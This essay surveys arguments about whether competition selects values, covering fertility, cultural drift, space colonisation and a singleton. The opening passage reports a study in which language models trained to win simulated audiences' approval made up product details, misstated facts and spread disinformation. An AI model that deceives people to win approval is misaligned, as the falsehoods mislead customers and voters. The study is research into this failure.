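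Dishonesty increased in five of the six cases. One model's text called a watch case silicone when the description didn't mention the material, and another's gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Populist language became more common in the speeches, as did encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in the posts.

Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing for Llama on the sales task, which is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The 6.3 percent gain in sales they pair with it comes from the other training method. The largest increase, 188.6 percent, is in Qwen's disinformation on social media, while Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter.

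Simulated audiences make it easy to run thousands of contests and see how training for approval changes a model. They are a less reliable guide to what real people would choose, since a simulated reader may prefer text in its own style. El and Zou tested one model on the sales task with human participants, who preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. This supports the simulated sales result, but it doesn't show that people liked the text because it was misleading. Some results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

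The experiment also leaves out much of what Millidge thinks makes honesty advantageous. The simulated customers never receive the watch case, so they cannot return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou suggest testing with real users, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

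## What does human history show about values that were selected, not chosen?

An experiment with simulated customers can cover only a short period of competition, but some competitions in human history lasted thousands of years. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming, which transformed how nearly everyone lived, although almost nobody chose it.

### How farming spread

In Assadi's account, farming replaced hunting and gathering because it produced more food from the same land. Farming societies could therefore support more people, and they tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Foragers had to move away, die or start farming too. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, according to work by the anthropologists Clark Larsen and Patricia Lambert that Assadi cites.

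A less healthy population can outgrow a healthier one if it has enough extra children. Suppose forager women have four children each and half survive to adulthood, while farming women have six and only 35 percent survive. Each farming woman then raises 2.1 children on average, compared with 2.0 for each forager. If farmers start as 1 percent of the population and keep this small advantage, they will make up 99 percent after about 190 generations, or 4,700 years. These figures are illustrative and leave out fighting, which would have sped up the process. Farming could have taken over this way without anybody noticing much change in a lifetime.

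Genetic evidence can help test whether farmers replaced foragers. If they did, their genes should have spread along with their crops, whereas the crops could have spread without the genes if foragers mostly learned to farm from their neighbours. Assadi calls his account of this replacement a plausible interpretation of genetic results that Robert Sokal and colleagues published in 1991. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that some people think more recent work on ancient DNA has tended to support it. Genetic evidence can show whose descendants populated the land, but not what either group would have preferred.

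Assadi admits in the interview that there are no memoirs by people who became farmers reluctantly, and that farming might even have been the better life, partly because it is still disputed how violent forager life was. He claims only that the story is a plausible account of one of the most important changes in human history. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the world, so they could not have rejected farming even if they had all wanted to.

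The example does not show that unchosen changes turn out badly in the end. Bostrom estimates that about 4 million people were alive when humans lived as hunter-gatherers, and that people now live perhaps three times as long as their Pleistocene ancestors did. Without farming there would have been no cities, and probably no modern medicine. Many generations of early farmers may have been worse off than foragers, but their distant descendants are much better off, so both people who fear competition and people who trust it can cite the example.

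### Did farming select values or only practices?

A forager could start growing wheat to feed her children without changing what she cared about. If that was all that happened, farming is a precedent for competition forcing people to live in ways they dislike, but not for it changing what they want.

Hanson thinks farming changed values too. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he says cultural selection favoured people who worked instead of playing and who paid attention to the future. The economist John Gowdy (2021) argues that farming fundamentally changed relationships between people, as a complex division of labour led to hierarchies based on inherited wealth. People who grow up in such a society may come to regard obedience and hard work as good in themselves, although a hierarchy can also last because its subjects cannot escape it.

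According to Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), these farming values have been declining since the industrial revolution. He thinks people behaved like farmers when farming required it, and returned to forager ways, which feel more natural, once they were rich enough. Foragers, in his view, were egalitarian because the weak joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them, and they settled problems by talking until they agreed. He sees modern democracy and our habit of debating the world's problems as versions of these forager practices. One reader asked how anyone could know that people were egalitarian more than 12,000 years ago.

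Hanson tested the theory by asking three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to score each as a move toward forager ways, farmer ways or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89 percent in the past century were toward forager ways. The figures were 59 and 65 percent for the two centuries before that, and 37 percent for 1400 to 1726. The timing fits his theory, but the models chose the changes as well as scoring them, so the results may reflect how language models describe history more than history itself.

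If Hanson is right, more than ten thousand years of farming selected new norms without removing the older desires those norms suppressed. This would be mildly reassuring about selection among humans, because values that competition suppresses could come back when competition eases. Uploads might not have this protection, since employers who edited their minds could remove the desires themselves.

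### Large families

In rich and peaceful countries, cultures rarely disappear through war or famine. Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left on culture, though they take centuries to have much effect.

Family size can change a population whether children inherit a preference for large families or learn it at home. If women in a group raise *n* children each and a share *r* of those children stay, the group's size is multiplied by *nr*/2 each generation. At nine children per woman, the Hutterites could lose seven of every nine children without shrinking. This explains how they could grow despite the high rates of leaving that Bostrom mentions.

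Hanson says the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, and he expects such groups to dominate the world within a few centuries. He gives no source for the doubling rate. At that rate, a group grows about 2.4-fold in a 25-year generation, which could happen if each woman raised six children and a fifth of those children left the group.

The result depends heavily on how many children leave. Suppose a group starts with a million members among 8 billion other people, its women always raise six children each, and everyone outside it, including those who have left, has two:

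| Children who leave | Growth per generation | Time to reach a billion members | Upper limit on share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 160 years | 100% |
| One in five | 2.4-fold | 200 years | 70% |
| One in three | 2-fold | 250 years | 50% |
| One in two | 1.5-fold | 430 years | 25% |
| Two in three | None | Never | Close to 0% |

The group's share of the population has an upper limit because people who leave, and their descendants, still count in the population. If 100 members have 300 children and half leave, 150 stay and 150 join the outside world. After many generations, leavers' descendants outnumber members three to one. Under these assumptions, a group can become a majority only if fewer than a third of its children leave, however long it keeps growing. The limit would be higher if people outside had fewer than two children each.

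Hanson compares these groups to the early Christians, who he says took over the Roman Empire by doubling this fast for three centuries. Such growth is mathematically possible, since fifteen doublings would multiply a population by about 33,000. But the Christians also won many converts, whereas the Amish and Haredim grow mainly by having children.

The projection also assumes that women go on having six children for centuries. In the interview, Assadi recommends a paper, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, that argues against the idea that high-fertility groups must eventually make the population grow faster. For example, average family size could fall from six to 1.8 inside a group and from two to 1.2 outside it. Children in the group would still have larger families than their neighbours, as their parents did, and the group's share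 of the population would keep rising, but each generation would be smaller than the last.

Selection for large families could therefore change what most people believe without ending population decline. Bostrom expected Malthus to be right eventually, but only if the environment stayed as it is now. Assadi thinks the question is still open.

### The dream time

Hanson's 2009 essay *This Is the Dreamtime* described how unusual the present is. As he recalls in *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), he argued that our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence than we do, in more fragmented worlds with slower innovation, and that our distant descendants will too. He also argued that the behaviour of both groups is more adaptive than ours, meaning it better helps them survive and leave descendants. Modern people can hold "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values" because their wealth protects them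 from the consequences.

Assadi gives the example of a subsistence fisherman, who can't afford to be wrong about where the fish are. But Assadi can hold any opinion about a rebellion in Russia without affecting his chances of surviving or having children. His interviewer points out that the fisherman could be just as wrong about Russia. The fisherman might also believe in water spirits, but Assadi replies that strange beliefs can be useful. He describes caribou hunters in Canada who used bones to divine where to hunt. This made their choice random, so the caribou couldn't learn which places to avoid. Assadi concedes that a fair comparison would need a list of all the beliefs people hold and the proportion that are adaptive.

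The dream time gives people freedom of action as well as belief. Societies can ban genetic engineering, and individuals can decide not to have children simply because they don't want any. Much of what Bostrom and Alexander want to protect, such as art for its own sake, also needs spare time and money. They fear this freedom will end, while Hanson has come to think the freedom itself is dangerous.

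### When weak selection is the danger

*Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which can stay on the road if it isn't going too fast, the road isn't too winding, and the steering responds quickly enough. Similarly, a culture can stay adaptive if there are enough rival cultures and enough selection among them to keep up with changes in the environment and the culture's own drift.

Hanson thinks these conditions held 300 years ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures existed, most of them resisted change, and their environment changed slowly. War, famine and disease were common, and when a culture drifted into bad habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single worldwide elite culture. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Cultures rarely die, and people admire activists who change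 them, whether or not the changes are adaptive.

He does not think this has harmed technology or business, where one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms that are hard for one person to change alone, such as how a society treats marriage or education. He compares these norms to the features that define a biological species. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A world with one dominant culture has plenty of change but almost no competition between whole cultures.

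Hanson finds low fertility the most plausible example of drift, and he suspects that drift also explains rising mental illness and excessive spending on medicine. He expects population and the economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Groups like the Amish would gradually take over, become rich and peaceful, and start to drift too. In October 2026, Hanson warned in *Overcoming Bias* that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways other than mass death and fragmentation to keep cultures adaptive.

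Bostrom and Alexander share the usual worry about values that help their holders spread. Hanson instead fears values that stop their holders from spreading. He even considers whether reviving poverty, war and disease might help, though he says the costs would obviously be severe.

But the two worries overlap, because Hanson also fears that selection will eliminate something he values. He says he loves the modern world of abstract, idealistic talk, which he regards as a return to forager ways, and he expects much less forager-like civilisations to replace it. He thinks this will happen because selection is weak now, which lets a culture adopt values it cannot sustain. If he is right, people who want to preserve art or free inquiry should worry about birth rates as well as competition.

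Hanson argues that even people with other goals should care about being adaptive, since a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything. This is a reason to want some descendants or successors, but not to want as many as possible. It also doesn't make every adaptive value good, since a culture could survive by giving up what its members wanted to preserve.

### Is Hanson right about decline?

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the blogger Ivan, who interviewed Hanson in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, agrees with him that modern culture is badly maladapted but is not convinced that civilisation will fall. His first reaction was that being replaced by the Amish did not sound bad compared with extinction. Some of his most open-minded friends have recent ancestors from insular, high-fertility groups, and by some counts a tenth of Americans are descended from the Mayflower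 Puritans. Still, he accepts that anyone who values individual autonomy, or the norm against hitting children, has a reason to keep the present civilisation going.

The Puritan example shows that the descendants of a strict sect can become liberal, so victory for the Amish might not last. But it also fits Hanson's prediction that the new civilisation would drift as ours has. Hanson may see the start of the next decline in a change of values that someone else welcomes as open-mindedness.

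Ivan thinks the weakest part of the argument is its prediction that innovation will collapse. Hanson bases this prediction partly on the economist Charles Jones's models, which link innovation to population, but Jones says his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, whom Ivan quotes, thinks specialised institutions have made research less dependent on population size, though he would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Population also seems a poor guide to where innovation happens, since Britain, as Ivan notes, began the industrial revolution with relatively few people.

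AI could also change the forecast. Hanson accepts that machines could keep the economy growing if human-level AI became cheap enough before the decline had gone too far. Ivan thinks Hanson is too pessimistic about how soon that could happen. But machines that replace missing workers would not repair human culture. Hanson says AIs or uploads would add to selection between cultures only if they were free to develop their own cultures, and the results might then be the ones Bostrom fears.

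Ivan also suspects that the argument is circular. Hanson wants to save parts of modern culture from natural selection, but he thinks the wish to defy natural selection is killing that culture. The argument is only partly circular, because a culture can keep many things that don't help it spread as long as they don't lower its birth rate too much. Music probably has very little effect on birth rates. A norm that makes large families unattractive may lower them a great deal, and Hanson offers no easy way to keep such a norm and also keep the culture alive.

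### Why the last two centuries may mislead

Recent history seems to show that people can often ignore competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi argues that nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules could make those countries more competitive. Constitutions and religions also preserve old decisions, whether or not they still bring an advantage. Assadi gives two reasons to doubt that this freedom will last.

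One is that people today have far more than they need to survive. He argues that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. In the interview, he credits the engineer Eric Drexler with a similar argument about technology. The laws of nature are fixed, so most kinds of task probably have a best method, and improvements will shrink as we approach it. If population kept growing after that, the Malthusian condition would return.

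The other reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to finish. A practice that brings an advantage under one technology may become useless under the next before it has spread everywhere. Generals are similarly said to always fight the last war, a criticism that Assadi points out is fair only if the next war will be very different. Farming had thousands of years to displace foraging, and a lasting stall in technology would give selection that kind of time again.

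The argument from income depends on population growth, which is uncertain if birth rates remain low. Digital minds could supply that growth, and so might groups like the Amish if their families stayed large. The argument from technology requires only a long slowdown. If Hanson is right that a shrinking population will stop innovating, it could begin within about a century, long before anyone reached the physical limits that Drexler describes. People might still be fairly rich then, but the groups with the largest families would have centuries to replace everyone else.

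## Could people with good values compete just as hard and keep them?

People with good values might be able to prevent this kind of replacement if they see it coming. In most of the examples so far, they lose ground because they spend time and money on leisure, art or kindness while their rivals put everything into growth. A patient agent could instead work, save and fight exactly as its most ruthless rivals do, then spend the proceeds on what it values once the competition is over. This is probably the most serious reply to the fear of unchecked competition, because someone can accept everything Bostrom and Alexander say about selection and still deny that good values are a handicap.

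### Happiness as a small payload

Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two civilisations that begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both would probably send self-replicating probes, which need fuel, engines, factories and an enormous store of technical data. An instruction to start producing happy lives later might make the data a billionth larger, and Shulman suggests that it might slow the probe by only a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, a much smaller effect than that of meteorites or the uneven spacing of stars.

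Probes could reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, because the expansion of the universe carries more distant ones away too quickly to catch. Over that distance, a penalty of a trillionth would be too small to matter, although over an unlimited distance the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Shulman also expects the instruction to survive the journey, since computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors.

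In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that controlled much of the initial frontier, but said it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Another reader worried that colonists would have to spend everything on weapons to keep what they had. Shulman answered that stars are very far apart, and that a threatened colony could still use up its resources quickly. Computers can do more with the same energy at lower temperatures, so the most efficient plan is to spend the energy over trillions of years. A threatened colony might only have to give up that plan. He also thought good values might help at the start, because launching the first probes would take a huge effort and few people would get excited about a project that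 did nothing but spread.

### Selection for patience

Five months later, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued more generally that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has just as much reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. He concluded that evolution does not favour self-interest as such.

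History seems to contradict this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, mostly pursue goals that are close in time and space, so the animals that multiply are those whose immediate desires happen to make them multiply. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want growth for some later purpose struggle to expand without compromising that purpose. The second is that values pass imperfectly from one generation to the next. A foundation, for example, can grow only by hiring people, and its aims slowly come to resemble those of the people available to hire. Neither problem would affect agents that could plan far ahead and make successors with exactly their own values.

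Christiano argues that selection among such agents favours patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 1 percent of her wealth each year and the other spends 4 percent. After a century, the patient investor has about 19 times as much as the other. People who care about the distant future may also have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape institutions that will last. Christiano expects that if selection is efficient, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

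The leisured uploads lost their majority because they spent a tenth of their income on leisure during the race. If they had postponed the leisure, they would have kept pace and kept their majority. But the uploads who lived during the race would have worked as hard as any drudge, and most of the benefit would have gone to their successors.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) named the idea and applied it to competition between humans and AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is power and resources people can use for whatever they later decide they want.

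The name comes from a proof in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then use the same method. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. The proof works because the players have the same moves available and want the same kind of result, whereas rival civilisations may differ in both.

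In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the "assumption" was really a goal, and a good one only if people could achieve it fairly easily and flexible influence would then get them most of what they really wanted. He doubted that humans could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. He also argued that people whose AI systems deferred to their mistaken judgments would do worse than a rival that made no such mistakes.

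Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI that would follow a broad instruction to gather influence while leaving its owner in control, so humans would not have to think of the strategy themselves. He did share the worry that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Christiano thought that if humans care less about the distant future than their rivals do, the rivals might gain a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai answered that a one-time loss could still take away much of the universe's potential value.

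### Why good values might still be a handicap

Carlsmith accepts that someone competing with an AI that wants paperclips could do everything it does until the very end, and then make something better than paperclips. But he lists several ways in which this kind of copying could fail. Most of them arise from what good people care about:

- Moral constraints rule out some strategies. Someone who refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a plan that depends on lying and stealing.
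- Some successful strategies may themselves involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A person who adopts one in order to prevent suffering later is already causing some of what they wanted to prevent.
- Good people may have to protect vulnerable dependants, such as biological humans. An attacker with no dependants of its own can threaten them.
- People who care what their successors value must spend something on preventing value drift. A rival who doesn't care saves the expense.
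- Power-maximizers may gain speed by burning resources that anyone else would want to keep.

Carlsmith also mentions that some values may be easier to spread by argument or propaganda than others. How easily a value spreads depends partly on the value itself and partly on the audience, who may be making a mistake when they adopt it.

Haste is more clearly a kind of mistake. An agent that never stops to ask whether its strategy causes suffering may beat one that asks, even if it would be horrified by the answer. Better advice, or an agreement that gave everyone time to think, might remove the advantage of haste, because the hasty agent would welcome the help on reflection. A power-maximizer would not have that reason to welcome it, because it would not regret anything it had done.

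Strategies that involve suffering may be less bad than they first appear. One reader of Shulman's post imagined that a probe running out of energy might feel as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little computing power, so even if they suffered, the happiness of later populations would greatly outweigh their suffering. The reader agreed that he had probably been too pessimistic. This answer satisfies people who add up happiness and suffering, but not those who think it wrong to make some minds suffer for the benefit of others.

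Carlsmith admits that his case is slightly unfair, because he can pick a rival from the whole range of possible values, and it would be very surprising if no possible rival had an advantage. The competitors that actually arise may not include the most dangerous kinds, which he regards as a reason for hope. But he doesn't take much comfort from the success of liberal societies, since a hundred years is a short test and nobody has tried most of the possible alternatives.

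### A race across space

The argument over power-maximizers goes back to Hanson's 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", which analyses a race to colonise space. Stars that nobody owns are a commons, and colonists burn the commons when they waste vast resources to travel slightly faster. Shulman gives the example of dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier.

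He points out that the Eudaimonians would do some of this too, burning a galaxy whenever they expected to gain more than one galaxy in return. As the reachable universe filled up, there would be less left to gain, so they would stop while the Locusts carried on. The Locusts therefore have an advantage only where burning a galaxy gains something, but less than a galaxy.

How much this matters depends on how much speed colonists gain through waste. Suppose patient colonists leave at time 0 and travel at speed *v*, while wasteful ones leave at time *T* and travel 1 percent faster. The patient colonists reach a galaxy at distance *d* at time *d*/*v*, and the wasteful ones reach it at *T* + *d*/(1.01*v*). These times are equal when *d* = 101*vT*. The wasteful colonists arrive first at every galaxy beyond that distance and at none closer.

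The same calculation works for other differences in speed. The table assumes that the patient colonists travel at nine-tenths of the speed of light, and it leaves out stops and the expansion of the universe.

| Extra speed of the wasteful colonists | Distance within which a 100-year head start is enough | Head start needed to be first out to 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9,000 light-years | 110 million years |
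| 1 in 10,000 | 900,000 light-years | 1.1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 90 million light-years | 11,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 90 billion light-years | 11 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 90 trillion light-years | 4 days |

If burning galaxies for fuel makes colonists a trillionth faster, a rival with a few days' head start can still reach everything first. If it makes them 1 percent faster, even a century's head start doesn't secure our own galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years across. A head start that is too short secures little, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Colonists with a tenth of the head start they need will be first to only a thousandth of the volume. Shulman's trillionth is an figure for the burden of carrying an instruction, and nobody knows whether burning galaxies would add a trillionth, 1 percent or nothing to colonists' speed.

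Arriving first is also of little use if a later arrival can take the territory. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, one reader gave perhaps an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so estimated that leaving power-maximizers completely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. The reader reasoned that targets in space are far away and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrived first could defend them with a small fraction of their own. But the most efficient giant structures might be easy to hit, because they couldn't move out of the way fast enough.

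The 20 percent figure assumes that patient colonists lose everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. The second assumption is too optimistic if waste adds much speed. If wasteful colonists travel 1 percent faster but patient ones leave a century earlier, perfect defences would protect the patient colonists' territory within 9,000 light-years, but the wasteful colonists would reach everything else first.

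The same reader put the chance that someone could deliberately cause vacuum decay at around 40 percent. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it, an agent with very few resources could ruin the future for everyone, and others could not protect themselves by matching its wealth or speed. All these percentages are one person's impressions, but the optimistic case depends on the answers to these questions about physics.

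### Why a free market might not be enough

Bostrom considers a peaceful version of the patient strategy, in which people who value a eudaemonic life invest in productive but unconscious enterprises and spend the profits on that life later. They could do this without help from the state. Today we don't usually think that governments should tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the strategy would work.

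The first is that property rights may be imperfect. Eudaemonic agents face the same danger when their share shrinks. Rivals may rob them and will reach most of the unclaimed territory first.

The savers' preference for a eudaemonic life also has to last, so they must either live indefinitely without losing it or pass it on undiluted. Even with accurate copying, learning and new abilities could change what an agent wants. He suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload copies itself before a major change and gives the copy authority to reverse the change if the copy disapproves of the result. The pact might well preserve the upload's values, but rivals who changed themselves without waiting for approval would get ahead.

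His remaining reason is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $1,000 for eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, and $100 from each of them would ensure it. They would all be better off if everyone paid. But if each contribution raises the probability by only one in a million, a person who gives $100 gets an expected benefit worth a tenth of a cent to them. So they all spend the money on something else, and no eudaemonic agents survive.

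Free-riding is less of a problem for the agents that Shulman and Christiano describe. Someone who values each additional happy life has a reason to create as many as they can, whether or not others do the same. The problem affects people who would like good lives to continue but don't much care who provides the resources for them, which probably describes most people who have thought about the question.

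### Patient fanatics

Patience is useful for any long-term goal, so selection for patience would not necessarily produce a good future. Christiano also relies on the claim that people's values, apart from their short-term interests, roughly match their stated moral views. He thinks a compromise between these views would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values but probably not 1,000 times worse, though he warns that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. He also thinks altruists would be responsible for most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 percent of the resources, because few other people would try to create large happy populations.

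In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) objects that fanatics care about the distant future too. Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists have had a vision of how the world should be and worked hard to bring it about. Crawford models a population in which patient altruists start at 1 percent and spread at a rate of 1.5, while a fanatical group starts at 0.2 percent and spreads at 1.8. Everyone else cares mainly about the short term and spreads at 1. The altruists grow to just over 20 percent of the population and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

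The result follows from the rates Crawford chose, and Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than the altruists forever. But it is doubtful that altruists would spread faster than every fanatical group in the long run. Altruists may have better judgment and be more willing to cooperate, but fanatics do well in times of fear and are readier to seize power. Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about who would win.

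In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) accepts that strategic altruists may survive, so selection need not eliminate altruism, but he expects them to be a minority. He argues that much present-day altruism comes from emotions that selection could remove, and that corporations and governments can plan strategically as well. He doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone take power from the rich and well connected. Egoists may also become just as patient, because someone who expects to live for billions of years has a selfish reason to care what happens millions of years from now.

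Tomasik is most doubtful about compassion for the powerless, such as animals, which he thinks would probably fade if Malthusian conditions returned. He is also wary of any theoretical argument for a dramatic change, because it is often easy to construct an equally convincing argument for the opposite. By default, he guesses that the future will contain roughly the same mix of altruism and selfishness found among powerful people today.

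### Will competition stop shaping values?

If every agent could postpone its pleasures and pass on its goals exactly, values would "decouple" from competition. Competition would still decide which strategies people used, but it would no longer favour one set of long-term goals over another. Whatever mixture of goals existed at that point would shape the rest of history.

A reader of Christiano's 2013 post pointed out that humans would first have to build such agents before selection had changed us much further, and give them the altruistic values we still have. The agents would then have to survive against rivals with less stable goals, and the reader suspected that minds designed to keep their values fixed might be too inefficient. Christiano thought a competitor that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won early by something like killing everyone else.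 He put the chance that people would keep their long-term values through the transition at above 50 percent but below 90, mainly because everyone wants the same outcome. The reader doubted this, since many AI researchers seemed content to build systems whose goals nobody could keep stable.

In a later debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor gave at least a 30 percent chance that competition would keep shaping values indefinitely. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can experiment with new designs and spread more freely. Some countries have been very influential through colonies that broke away from them.

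Suppose two lineages start at the same size. The careful one spends 1 percent of its income checking that its copies keep its values, so it grows 1 percent more slowly than the careless one. In the careless lineage, 5 percent of the members who still share the founder's values lose them during each doubling. After the careless lineage has doubled 100 times, it is twice as large as the careful one, but only 0.6 percent of its members still have the founder's values. The careful founder has far more successors who share her values. But most of the population now belongs to the careless lineage, whose members have many different values for selection to act on.

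The careful lineage would keep its majority if checking took much less than 1 percent of its resources and its rivals didn't have too many doublings to overtake it. Comparing two copies of a file takes almost no resources, but checking a mind that has learned from centuries of experience may take a great deal, especially if its founder wanted some of its values to change. One reader of Shulman's post thought it bizarre to try to dictate what beings billions of years from now should care about, since they will be in a much better position to know what they want. A lineage that agreed would have to let its members revise their values through reflection while preventing competition from changing them.

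## Would it take a single world authority to stop the process?

Even a lineage that carefully guards its own values cannot stop a careless rival from outgrowing it. Bostrom concludes that if competition leads by default towards one of his bleak scenarios, only a singleton, or single world authority, could prevent it. He argues that harmful variants will keep arising whatever anyone does, so society has to change which variants succeed. Because a country that tried this alone would fall behind rivals that did not, he argues that the rules have to cover everybody.

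He first rejects two arguments for doing nothing. One is that whoever wins the competition deserves the world's resources. But if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, and nobody would call its victory good. The other is that resistance is hopeless because the fitter type always wins. But which type is fitter depends partly on laws and institutions, which people can change.

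### Why careful copying is not enough

The most direct approach would be to stop agents that care only about growth from appearing. Copying errors are the easier cause to prevent, since uploads could check each copy before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control software of self-replicating machines, so that almost any random change would wreck the machine instead of altering its behaviour. Parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations.

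Most new variants would come from other sources. Modules from different minds may combine in unforeseen ways, and growing up, learning or a persuasive idea can change what someone wants. To rule all this out, a society would have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation of itself. Bostrom calls such a world "fossilized" and thinks it would be undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because he expects that some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

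This step of the argument is strong, because prevention has to work almost every time. If each of a million uploads has a one-in-a-million chance per year of becoming a pure growth-seeker, an average of one will do so each year, and the chance that none does in a decade is about 1 in 22,000. Bostrom therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for cases where the harm is clear and the burden is small. His example is a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

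### Taxing one way of life to support another

If growth-seekers are bound to appear, the alternative is to keep them from multiplying faster than everyone else. Societies already affect who multiplies through their laws, prices and attitudes, usually without meaning to, and Bostrom proposes doing it deliberately. The rules would need to restrain only agents that reduced the room left for eudaemonic ones, and would not have to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere.

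A government could tax the outsourcing of mental work rather than ban it, and use the revenue to subsidize eudaemonic minds. Uploads would still outsource the tasks where doing so was most profitable, and the government could raise the tax until eudaemonic minds were no longer outcompeted.

The necessary tax can be quite low. Take the earlier example, in which eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of their income on leisure and their rivals reinvest everything, and suppose that both earn the same return. The government takes a fraction *t* of the rivals' income and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, who spend a tenth of that on leisure too. If eudaemonic agents earn a share *x* of all income before tax, the two types grow equally fast when

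1 − *t* = 0.9 × (1 + *t*(1 − *x*)/*x*)

which gives *t* = 0.1*x*/(0.9 + 0.1*x*). The tax is 5.3 percent if eudaemonic agents earn half of all income and 1.1 percent if they earn a tenth. A small group costs less to support because many taxpayers share the bill.

Deciding who qualifies for the subsidy is the harder problem. An upload that had lost consciousness might still talk about its feelings, and the subsidy would give it a reason to. Officials who could not tell the difference would be paying for imitations of conscious minds, which might be cheaper to run than conscious ones. Leisure is easier to check than consciousness, so the policy looks better suited to preventing a world of drudgery than a world without conscious experience.

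### Why one country could not do it alone

A country that taxes its most productive agents to support less productive ones gives up some growth. If its neighbours do not do the same, Bostrom argues, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", among countries instead of individuals. In the long run, countries with such a policy would become marginal, disappear or abandon it. Countries that foresaw this might abandon the policy early, before competition had marginalised or eliminated any of them.

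We can estimate the length of the long run from this example. After the tax, everyone in the protective country grows more slowly by exactly the tax rate, while a rival country full of growth-seekers grows at the full rate. The table shows how many times the rival's economy must double before the protective country's share of the world economy falls from half to 1 percent.

| Share of the country's income earned by eudaemonic agents | Tax needed | Rival doublings | If the rival doubles monthly | If the rival doubles every 20 years |
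|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 126 | 10.5 years | 2,500 years |
| 10% | 1.1% | 603 | 50 years | 12,000 years |
| 1% | 0.11% | 5,970 | 500 years | 120,000 years |

A country that devoted half of its economy to eudaemonic lives could become insignificant within a decade or so of upload growth. A country that devoted only a tenth would never become insignificant through growth alone, because that would take 603 doublings. No economy can grow that much, since it would have to become about 10^181 times as large and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth would stop while the country still held a substantial share.

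So this step is weaker than Bostrom suggests, at least for a country with modest aims. It holds if the rival can take what the protective country owns, or if the protective country tries to protect a great deal. Bostrom allows that it fails if eudaemonic lives are no less productive than other lives, and Hanson's evidence on rest makes that exception a little more plausible.

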